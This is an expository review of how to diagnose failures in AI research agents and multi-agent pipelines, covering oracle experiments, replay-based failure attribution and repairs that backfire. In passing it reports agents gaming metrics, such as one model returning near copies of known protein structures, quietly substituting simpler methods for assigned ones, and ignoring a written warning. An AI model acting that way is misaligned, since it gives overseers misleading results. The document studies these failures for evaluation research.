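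The score is the agent's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the full range of the measure, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.1. The best agent, The AI Scientist v2, uses a four-stage tree search and averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a greedy agent that keeps a change only if the validation score improves, averaged 0.192. The tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues' project ranked last, although tree search had been their best strategy. This suggests that how well a search strategy works depends heavily on the tasks and the rest of the system.

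Zou and colleagues think that greedy search does well when many small changes help, and that broader search does better when few do. They built an agent that starts greedily and broadens its search when progress stalls, and it beat all six. Since they designed it after seeing the results on these tasks, it needs a test on new ones. They also found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. In *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version with eight tasks, the team had reported that more diverse exploration was associated with better results.

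The study includes no oracle, but adding one would take fairly little work. After the search ended, the researchers could test every program from each run, use half of the test data to pick the best one, and grade it on the other half. This would show whether some strategies find good programs and then fail to submit them.

### Original settings and published details

A hyperparameter oracle would give the agent the original researchers' settings and leave everything else to the agent. In the nearest published experiment, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt biological AI models without internet access. Each agent got the training data, 12 hours on one GPU, and either the original paper's full text or only its abstract. One of the models, ProteinMPNN, designs a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape. The table shows how well the rebuilt versions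 recovered natural sequences, as a percentage of the released model's score, averaged over three attempts.

| Agent's model | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Average | 84.5% | 92.2% |

All four models did better with the full paper, by 7.7 points on average (standard error about 3). But the paper also describes ProteinMPNN's architecture and how to prepare the data, so the hyperparameters may account for only a small part of the gain. ProteinMPNN's code is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that agents remembered some of it, so an agent with only the abstract may already have known some of the settings.

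The study's other two models couldn't show a gain. On a molecular design tool, every agent scored about 100% with or without the paper. On RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures, the agents mostly failed, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highly by returning near copies of known structures.

Claude Opus 5 matched the released ProteinMPNN when given only the abstract and beat it when given the paper, probably because it optimised harder for this one measure than the original researchers did. So published settings are not necessarily the best. They suit the original code, hardware and training time, and an agent that writes its own version may need a different learning rate.

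In *RECLAIM*, a benchmark by Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), agents have to reproduce one number from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The researchers recorded the configuration that produced each number but withheld it from the agent. The agent gets the paper, whatever its authors released and the target number, and must work out which of the paper's experiments to run. In one example, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, from a particular image model trained with 16 examples per class.

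The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 15% of those without code. These groups contain different papers, so the differences aren't oracle gains. It would be easy to rerun the benchmark with the recorded configurations supplied and compare the results paper by paper. That would measure the gain from knowing which experiment to run, but this is only part of the settings and may not include details such as the learning rate.

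*AgentHPOBench* (2026) scores 12 language models on how well they adjust hyperparameters from one trial to the next. All 12 scored between 94 and 96 on an image-classification task, but their scores ranged from 0 to 138.7 on Room Selector Tuning. A hyperparameter oracle could make a large difference on the second task and probably very little on the first. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how tuning affects a whole project.

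More capacity for tuning doesn't necessarily lead to better settings, either. *ResearchGym* (2026) let agents run several experiments in parallel, partly to let them try more hyperparameters. The agents spent their time on coordination problems and did worse than when they ran experiments one after another. On one reinforcement-learning task, an agent launched three jobs, got empty logs, and ended with a score of zero.

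A bad setting can also make a good idea look bad. In one of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' runs, an agent predicting magnetic interactions between atoms added a related prediction task to the training, and its score fell. The agent noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours available. It kept the idea, trained a larger model for longer, and reached a bronze-medal score, which later refinements raised to gold. If it hadn't noticed the short training time, it might have dropped the idea, and anyone reading the log could have blamed the idea stage.

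### An experiment to isolate the hyperparameters

A clean test could use papers whose authors released code and data but no trained model, so that the agent has to train it. The experimenter would remove the hyperparameters from the code and the paper, then run the same agent under four conditions:

- The agent chooses its own settings.
- The agent gets the original settings.
- The agent chooses its own settings, and a standard search program then tunes its finished code.
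- The agent gets plausible settings from a different paper, as a sham.

Every condition would have the same time for coding and for the final training run. The search program would have to pick settings on validation data, because picking them on test data would bring back the best-of-n problem. If tuning the finished code helped more than supplying the original settings, it would probably be because the agent's code needs different values from the original code. If the sham did as well as the original settings, any gain would probably come from the time saved rather than the values. If neither the original nor the tuned settings helped, the hyperparameters would not be the bottleneck.

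Detecting a rise from 27% to 42% would take about 150 runs per condition, ideally on 150 different papers. RECLAIM has only 33 suitable papers, but Salunkhe and colleagues identified about 300 candidates in their initial sample of NeurIPS papers. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, 600 runs of 20 hours would cost $24,000, plus the cost of the language model and the extra tuning.

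## Correcting a single step in a failed run

The experiments described so far measure averages over many runs. The same approach can also help find which step made a single run fail, by correcting one step, replaying the run from that point, and checking whether it now succeeds.

### Ng's rule for blaming a component

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) explains the procedure with a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. A detector finds the cat and crops the picture around it, and a classifier then judges the breed. Suppose the crop is poor and the classifier gives the wrong answer, but a skilled person could still have recognised the cat from that crop. Either component could be at fault. Ng's test is to draw the correct box by hand and run the classifier on the new crop. If the answer is now right, Ng attributes the error to the detector, and otherwise to the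 classifier.

For three components A, B and C, where A feeds B and B feeds C, the rule is:

1. Make A's output perfect and run B and C on it. If the final result is right, blame A.
2. Otherwise, make B's output perfect and run C. If the result is right, blame B.
3. Otherwise, blame C.

The rule always attributes a failure to exactly one component, even when two are at fault. In Ng's second example, a self-driving car has a car detector and a pedestrian detector that both feed a path planner. Suppose the detectors miss another car and a pedestrian in the same scene. If the tester corrects one detector at a time, the planned path stays wrong both times, and the rule attributes the failure to the planner, which made no mistake.

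The opposite problem arises when either of two corrections would be enough. Suppose a research agent has to train a model to 80% accuracy and reaches 78%. Its plan uses only half of the available data, and its code sets the learning rate too low. Fixing either fault would raise accuracy to 81%. The rule tests the plan first, so it attributes the failure to the plan. The table shows the possible effect of this over 100 invented failures.

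| What rescues the run | Runs | Blamed if the plan comes first | Blamed if the code comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a correct plan | 20 | Plan | Plan |
| Only correct code | 15 | Code | Code |
| Either one | 40 | Plan | Code |
| Neither one alone | 25 | A later stage | A later stage |

One order attributes 60 failures to the plan, and the other attributes 20. Ng acknowledges that swapping the order of the car's two detectors could give "slightly different results", but says either order gives good guidance. That is true only if few runs can be rescued by correcting either component. When B works entirely from A's output, it makes sense to test A first, because a perfect output from B would hide any mistake A made. In the research example the two faults are independent, so blaming the earlier one is just a convention.

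### The earliest decisive error

Who&When is a dataset of 127 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents have different roles. An orchestrator might write the plan and tell another agent which web pages to open. Each run has a label for the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made its decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the same convention as in Ng's rule.

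The annotators, however, read the logs separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, without correcting any steps. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the dataset came out, leading models identified the labelled step less than 10% of the time. Identifying the responsible agent is easier, since a run has only a few agents but often dozens of steps.

Some of the low accuracy came from the prompts. On the harder part of the dataset, Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps in the log and adding a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. The labels were also part of the problem. The team reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. The other uncertain runs had two agents at fault, or no clear error at the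 labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear runs and 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, also finds that many failures have several plausible explanations, and attributes earlier poor results largely to the benchmarks.

A model can also score well on a dataset by guessing. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct for 67% to 96% of failures in existing test sets. On the failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm, the same guess does about as well as chance.

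### Replaying a run with a correction

*DoVer* tests such explanations by making the correction. The system saves its state at every step. After a failure, a model reads the log, proposes a faulty step, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step. The agents continue from there three times for each edit. Ma and colleagues count an explanation as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. They used GPT-4o on three sets of web and general-assistant tasks and one set of mathematics problems.

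| Tasks | Replays that succeeded | Explanations validated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 17.6% | 16.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. In one run, the edited instruction was for a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages could solve three of the inconclusive cases. They also found runs that any one of several edits could repair, which is another reason to doubt that a failure has one decisive step.

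Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use replay to produce training labels. An analyser model sees the failed run and the reference solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn and lets the system continue. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For successful runs, the researchers corrupt a step and keep the run if it now fails. They used the resulting 2,000-plus labelled failures to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They report that it beat larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. This result may not mean much now, because the comparison was with 2025 models and the benchmark's labels are often uncertain.

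Stopping at the first success makes the labels sensitive to luck. Suppose the true error is at step 21, and each earlier replay has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one of the first 20 replays succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, in which case the label would be too early. The analyser also knows the answer. The researchers ask it not to reveal the complete solution, but even a partial leak would bias the labels towards early steps.

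A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, uses only injected errors. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly, then introduces one error. This has produced 12,326 failed runs in which the error's location is known. That is an advantage, but injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves. A run can also fail after the injection for another reason, because an agent that succeeded once may not succeed every time.

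### How much of a rescue is luck

A corrected replay might succeed only because the agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures of three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. When they reran a task with the model's temperature set to 0, the same failure came back only 67.97% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure raised this to 80.78%. Methods that restarted the whole task rescued at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts, while a single targeted correction, made after replaying the earlier steps, rescued 20.15%.

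Canale and Soulis measured how often a failed run succeeds by luck when it is rerun without a correction. In their simulated back office for an online shop, small models handle refunds, recalls and stock. A stronger model reads a failed run and may replace one action. The small model then continues five times from the replaced action and, as a placebo, five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

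Placebo replays from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, although the runs were supposed to be reliable failures. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, the small model succeeded only 3.5% of the time. The chance of recovery therefore depends on where the replay starts, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

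If an unedited replay succeeds 27.7% of the time, at least one of three will succeed 62% of the time, and at least two will succeed 19% of the time. *DoVer*'s main results include no unedited replays, so it is hard to say how many of its rescues were luck. On AssistantBench the share was probably small, since Luan and colleagues used some of the same tasks and saw few spontaneous recoveries. On the mathematics problems it could be large, because the system had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems and many of those failures may have been bad luck.

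Of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points above the placebo, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. With 62 failures in the test, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

A replay also has to restore the run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed program in place of the model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshot did not include the position in the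 random-number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once the snapshot included this position, every copy matched the original. The final grade never changed in these tests, but a language model might react to a different sequence of tool failures in a way that a fixed program does not.

The experimenter must restore the files as well as the conversation. If an agent deleted half of its data at step 10, correcting that step in the log will not bring the data back. The agent would then continue from a combination of log and files that could never have occurred.

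### Early mistakes and late repairs

In one of the failures that Canale and Soulis examined, a correction could work at more than one step. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because a required e-mail was missing or incomplete. The table groups the corrections that the 13 models proposed.

| Correction | Models | Successes with the correction, each model | Successes with the original action |
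|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up one particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Step 34 is the earliest tested step at which a correction led to success, so it would be the decisive error by the Who&When definition. But rewriting the e-mail nine steps later worked much more reliably, in 43 of 45 continuations. This repaired the run but doesn't explain why the agent wrote a bad e-mail. Also, with only five replays, even five successes against one is barely significant for a single model at the 5% level (p = 0.048 by Fisher's exact test).

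If a research run is graded on its conclusion, supplying the correct conclusion at the last step will always rescue the run, but this reveals nothing about the earlier steps. Choosing the earliest correction that rescues the run avoids that problem. However, an early correction may fail even when it fixes a real mistake, because the agent can make the same mistake again later.

Canale and Soulis saw signs of this when models supervised runs as they happened and could intervene once. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something. It gained 30.6 points over the placebo, compared with 45.2 on the same failures when it could read the whole run first. Canale and Soulis suggest that the early reading left the later decision to the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for steps that interact, but its validation so far covers only synthetic cases.

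### The price of replaying research

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much time and computing power replay would take for research agents. For twelve weeks at Amazon, agents repeatedly edited the training programs or settings of two book-recommendation systems and kept the changes that improved a score. One round of editing and training took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs for the first system, and 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU for the second.

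Suppose an experimenter tests one step with five corrected replays and five placebo replays, and each replay needs one round of training. The test would take 140 hours on the first system, at 14 hours per round, and 5 hours on the second, at 30 minutes per round. Testing 20 steps of one failed run this way to find the earliest decisive error would take 2,800 hours on the first system. It would take even longer if the effect of a correction only appeared after several rounds.

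Another option, which takes less compute, is to replay only the decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how agents manage the information in their context, edits what the model sees at one point in the run and checks whether its next decision improves. The paper argues that full reruns take a lot of compute and are hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. Replaying the decision can show whether an agent would have chosen a different experiment, but not whether the project would then have succeeded.

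### Labelling failures from the logs

Because replay is expensive, most explanations of failure still come from reading logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other identified three.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports on four attempts to have AI agents carry out a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as ideas and planning, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Trehan and Chopra then labelled the main problems in each attempt.

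| Project | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents | Failed during execution | Implementation drift, training-data bias |
| Planning in world models | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, poor experimental judgement |
| A new training loss for world models | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, training-data bias |
| Detecting jailbreaks | Paper accepted | Training-data bias, memory problems |

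Implementation drift means the agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one when it ran into difficulty. Training-data bias means it fell back on familiar libraries and formats despite its instructions. The successful project also had training-data bias, so that problem alone does not guarantee failure. Only the failed projects had implementation drift, but with four projects that could easily be a coincidence.

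The drift may also have been a symptom of another problem. In the project on planning, the agent switched to a simpler method after hitting time limits with only 1% of the training steps done. If the time limit was the obstacle, an agent that followed the plan would have failed too. Replaying from that point with a longer limit would help separate the two explanations. A similar test is possible in the project on a new training loss. Trehan and Chopra trace its problems to one error in coding the baseline, so an experimenter could supply a working baseline and see whether the agent still simplified everything else.

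Reading the logs can still show a lot about why a run failed. When the evaluation program in Amazon's second system could not finish within its 600-second limit, eleven rounds in a row produced no usable score, and the reason is clear without a replay. Reading can also rule out causes, since an error can't have affected the result if no later step used its output. Trained readers can agree closely on the labels, though they may agree on an error that made no difference to the outcome. *Verifying the Verifiers* uses labels to separate agents' mistakes from defects in the tasks, and its human annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 on software tasks.

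Counting labels adds another risk, because the counts may reflect how the tasks were built. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in a set of attacks on agents had reached the agent through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share of successes is not by itself evidence of a weakness in how agents treat such responses.

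A model's agreement with other models about where a run went wrong is also a poor predictor of whether it can repair the run. Canale and Soulis labeled each failure with the step that most models chose as the point where the run went wrong. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

Chandran and colleagues name a "root cause" for each of the five kinds of failure they saw in Amazon's runs, but the logs don't contain enough evidence for some of these explanations. They attribute repeated experiments to limited context and the lack of a lasting memory for negative results. In the second system, however, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instruction file contained a warning that this caused overfitting and should not be tried again. Since the warning was written down,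 the agent may have lost track of it, or may have read it and decided that this time was different, as it sometimes claimed. An experimenter could restore the moment before one of these decisions, repeat the warning in the latest message, and record what the agent proposes next. This would take no training time, and a few dozen repetitions with and without the added warning would probably show which explanation is right.

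## Why repairing the stage that was blamed may not help

Correcting a stage's output can show that a correct output would help, but not what happens when someone tries to improve the stage itself, for instance by rewriting its prompt, adding examples or giving it a stronger model. The improved stage may make new errors, and later stages may handle its changed output badly. Nobody seems to have tested this carefully on research agents. The evidence comes from image captioning, self-driving cars, customer service and simulated household tasks, so the size of the effects may not carry over.

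### Later stages that depend on earlier mistakes

Co-adaptation occurs when the later stages of a pipeline have been adjusted to compensate for the usual errors of earlier ones. Suppose a research agent's planning stage usually forgets to reserve data for validation, so the team adds an instruction to the coding stage's prompt to hold out 20% of the training data. If an experimenter then supplies expert plans that already reserve 20%, the coding stage still holds out 20% of what remains, and the model trains on 64% of the data instead of 80%. The final score may fall even though the plans are better. The oracle would then show a negative gain for planning, although the problem is the added instruction in the coding stage's prompt.

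Training can create the same dependence if a later model learns from an earlier model's outputs. People create it manually when they adjust a scaffold until the whole system works. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and those assumptions become outdated as the model becomes more capable.

Some methods for improving pipelines assume this problem doesn't occur. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) is about choosing a model for each module of a system, and its analysis assumes that a better model in one module never makes another module worse. The assumption is convenient because trying every combination of models is infeasible, but it fails when modules have co-adapted.

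### Crowd workers correct an image-captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used crowd workers as the oracle for each component of an image captioning system. A visual detector lists what is in the image using a 1,000-word vocabulary. A language model, which never receives the image, turns those words into 500 likely captions. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks one.

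The workers corrected each component's output on 1,000 pictures. For the detector, they added missing objects and activities and removed false ones. For the language model, they removed captions that made no sense or were not fluent. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption was satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

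| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker did. This is partly because the reranker comes last, so workers who correct it choose the final caption themselves. The gains from fixing each component separately sum to 27.5 points, close to the gain from fixing them all together, so the fixes interacted little on average.

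Some fixes made the caption worse, which the average does not show. One picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The corrected word list contained only the prominent things in the picture. But the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the system wrote a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original caption.

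Supplying correct activities caused similar problems, with captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop of seven pictures in 1,000 may be noise, but the ratings for language and common sense fell too. Correcting only the objects gave a slightly higher share of satisfactory captions (69.1%) than correcting both objects and activities (68.0%).

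Fixing the detector also slightly lowered the ratings of pictures whose original captions were already satisfactory. Some of that drop may have occurred because the pictures were chosen for their high first ratings, as with the perfect scores in RExBench.

The developers trained each component separately, so this language model was not fitted to the detector's errors, and its estimates of which sentences are likely were fixed. The effect on a repair is much the same, though. Nushi and colleagues conclude that a better detector would need a more capable language model to go with it.

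### An improvement that hurts even after retraining

Retraining the later stages on the improved input would fix co-adaptation, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that this isn't always enough. They studied part of a self-driving system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and a car detector and a pedestrian detector use its estimates. They replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. They also tested the detectors with true depths. The table shows average precision for two detector designs.

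| Task and detector | Original depth model | Better depth model | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Supplying true depth added 19 to 28 points, so an oracle experiment would make depth estimation look well worth improving. Actually improving the depth estimates lowered three of the four scores and left the fourth unchanged. The drops for cars are only about one point, and the table has no error bars, but the drop of nearly 7 points for pedestrians is harder to dismiss as noise.

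Wu and colleagues give a different explanation for each task. In car detection, the better depth model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most cars are. Its score on the depth test rose because of an improvement that the car detector couldn't use. Similarly, a research agent's planning stage could score higher on its plans by writing better literature reviews while its choice of controls got worse.

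The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. However, the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, which made it worse at recognising nearby ones. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20 with Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 with Frustum PointNet. For Point-RCNN, this only recovered the original system's score.

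### A bottleneck that resisted repair

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, ran an oracle substitution on each module of a customer-service agent and then tried to repair each module. The agent handles the online-shop requests in τ-bench, and each module is a separate call to a language model:

- Query rewriter: restates the customer's message.
- Planner: works out what the customer wants and extracts the details.
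- Router: picks a tool, such as one that changes the address on an order, and fills in its arguments.
- Response generator: writes the reply after the program has called the tool.

The experiment covers only the agent's first action on each task. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a reference output for every module. Gemini 2.5 Flash then acted as a judge and gave each of the agent's outputs a severity between 0 (no error) and 0.99, depending on how far it fell short of the reference. The failure index F combines the four severities:

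F = −[log(1 − sev_1) + log(1 − sev_2) + log(1 − sev_3) + log(1 − sev_4)]

A severity of 0 adds nothing to F, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.95 adds 3.0, so one serious error outweighs several mild ones. On the test tasks, F (lower is better) averaged 1.87 when the agent's first tool matched the reference and 4.69 when it didn't.

The contribution of module i, ΔF_i, is an oracle gain. It is how much F falls from the original run when the reference output replaces that module's output and the later modules run again. Yoon and Kim calculated it on 500 diagnosis tasks.

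They then repaired one module at a time and tested the result on separate tasks. The repair adds five examples to the module's prompt, taken from its worst mistakes on the diagnosis tasks. Each example shows the input, the wrong output and the reference output. In the table, a negative change in F is an improvement.

| Module | Contribution (GPT-4o mini) | Change in F after repair, GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-32b |
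|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | −0.191 | −0.402 | −0.659 |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.043 | −0.053 | Not tested |
| Router | 1.018 | +0.243 | −0.013 | +0.683 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.024 | −0.094 | Not tested |

The router had the largest contribution with all three models and on a small set of airline tasks. Yet it was the worst module to repair in every agent, and the query rewriter, which had the smallest contribution with GPT-4o mini, was the best. For GPT-4o mini, repairing the router caused statistically significant harm, and the difference between repairing the router and the rewriter was also significant. The improvement from repairing the rewriter was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.086).

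Replacing the router's output with the reference output on the test tasks, instead of repairing the router, lowered F by 2.007 for GPT-4o mini (from 3.687) and by 1.795 for Llama. So the diagnosis seems right in that a correct router output would help. How much it would help is uncertain, because F includes the severity of the replaced module. Supplying the reference output reduces the router's own severity to about zero, which lowers F even if the customer gets no better service. This is clearest for the response generator, whose entire contribution of 0.589 is its own severity because nothing comes after it.

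### Was it co-adaptation?

Yoon and Kim attribute the harm to co-adaptation, which they call a "linguistic contract". They argue that the response generator has adapted to the router's usual output, including its errors, and that the added examples change this output in ways the response generator can't handle. Repairing the query rewriter mostly changes wording, which later modules handle more easily.

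Co-adaptation was measured by giving the router clean input and comparing F when the router ran again with F when it kept its old output. If F was more than 0.05 lower when the router ran again, the task was counted as one where the router compensates. These tasks made up 98.2% of the total for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, the two agents that the repair harmed, and 0% for Llama 4 Scout, which the repair left about the same.

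This is weak evidence because there are only three agents, and the measure mostly shows that the router works better with better input, as any competent module would. A module fitted to the errors of earlier modules should do worse with clean input, which happened on 40 of the 500 tasks for GPT-4o mini's planner, two for its router and none for its response generator. The measure also concerns how the router responds to the planner, whereas the explanation is about how the response generator responds to the router.

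A simpler explanation is that the examples made the router worse at choosing tools. With GPT-4o mini, the router picked the reference tool in 42 of 111 test tasks before the repair and 37 after it. With Qwen3-32b, the number fell from 22 of 49 to 12. A wrong tool raises F whether or not the later modules have adapted to anything.

The examples may have been a poor guide to the test tasks. GPT-4o mini's router picked the reference tool on 97.6% of the 500 diagnosis tasks, so it chose a wrong tool on only 12. All five examples still showed wrong tools, because the repair uses the most severe mistakes. The router picked the reference tool on only 37.8% of the test tasks, so the two sets must have differed a lot. Qwen3-32b also received examples of GPT-4o mini's mistakes instead of its own.

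Other repairs to the router had almost no effect, including having GPT-5 rewrite its instructions (F changed by −0.014) and running it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Yoon and Kim take this as a sign that the harm is specific to adding correction examples. But it is odd that the stronger model produced almost none of the 2-point fall that the oracle achieved.

Part of the oracle's advantage may be impossible for any router to match. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel one order and change the address on another. The reference plan named the cancellation as the main request, and the agent's plan named a modification. A stronger model could make a choice as sensible as the reference plan's and still lose marks. The router also often gave an item's name where the shop's system needs a catalogue number. An agent usually finds such numbers by looking up the order, but only the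 first action counts here. If the number wasn't in the router's input, no new prompt or model could have produced it.

Another limitation is that the severity scores may depend on the judge. When GPT-4o rescored 50 tasks, it agreed well with Gemini overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.772, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the alpha for the router was only 0.128. Both judges gave most router outputs nearly the same high severity, so there was little variation in the scores from which to measure agreement. They still ranked the router's errors above the query rewriter's on 42 of the 50 tasks. The agents were also fairly weak models by current standards, and the repairs were tested in only one shop with one arrangement of modules.

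### Runs that a repair breaks

A correct oracle changes only wrong outputs, so it should break a successful run only where later stages relied on a wrong output or mishandle the correct one. A real repair can also turn right outputs into wrong ones. In the test of GPT-4o mini's router, the added examples changed the chosen tool in 11 of 111 tasks, and at least five of those changes replaced the reference tool with another.

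Suppose a share f of runs fail before the repair. If the repair rescues a share r of the failures and breaks a share d of the successes, the change in success is

f × r − (1 − f) × d

This is positive only if f is greater than d / (r + d). *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses this threshold to predict when intervening in a running agent that seems likely to fail will help. On HotPotQA, a question set that agents answered correctly 57% to 70% of the time, the interventions never helped consistently and often did harm. With one small model, even the best setting was 2 to 3 points below the baseline. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the same model failed about 89% of the time, which is above the estimated threshold of 82%, and no intervention lowered performance. A threshold of 82% means the intervention was about 4.6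 times as likely to break a run that was going well as to rescue one that was going badly.

Some repairs do much better. *DAAF* (2026) describes a system that learns from interventions that were actually run to trace a failure to a specific editable part of an agent. On unseen telecom tasks, it recovered 62.65% of failures and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had worked. If both rates hold elsewhere, the repair is worth making whenever more than about 5% of runs fail. The two papers define their rates on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repair quality matters a great deal.

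Research agents often fail, so a repair has few successful runs to break. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and a repair rescues 5% of the failures, the repair would have to break more than 45% of the successes to do net harm. As agents improve, the same repair would become harder to justify because there would be fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break.

### The best repair depends on who continues the run

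Like a plan, a repair also has to suit the agent that will work with it. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs by an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and listed possible corrections to single steps. They scored each correction by comparing it with unedited replays from the same step, as Canale and Soulis did.

On ALFWorld, corrections chosen using five replays each by the 7B agent itself raised its success rate by about 82 points. Corrections chosen using 20 replays each by the larger Qwen2.5-14B raised it by only 63 points, about as much as a single replay by the 7B agent achieved. The 14B agent often recovers without help at steps where the 7B agent can't, so its replays show no gain from a correction there. In one run, the best correction for the 7B agent was to go to the fridge at the first step. The 14B agent already succeeded from that step unaided,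 and its best correction was the same action 20 steps later.

Noise doesn't explain all of the difference. Liao and Liang collected new replays for 37 runs where the two agents had preferred different corrections, and on average each agent still did better with its own choice. They also trained the 7B agent for one round on successful corrections. When the improved version chose corrections for the original, its choices lost 55 to 60 points. The improved version no longer needed a correction at 73% to 82% of the positions where the original had needed one.

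These agents are small, and the tasks are simulations that a program can restore exactly. The losses were smaller in a simulated online shop. On another set of customer-service tasks, the choice of correction hardly mattered, so the choice of model hardly mattered either. Still, a team may have to measure its bottleneck again after each model update.

### Testing a repair before building it

Nushi and colleagues suggest feeding only some of the workers' corrections back into the system, to simulate a component that is better but not perfect. An experimenter could also replace a few correct outputs with typical mistakes, to see how many runs can break before the gain disappears. This takes little extra work once the oracle outputs exist, and it gives a more realistic estimate than a perfect stage does.

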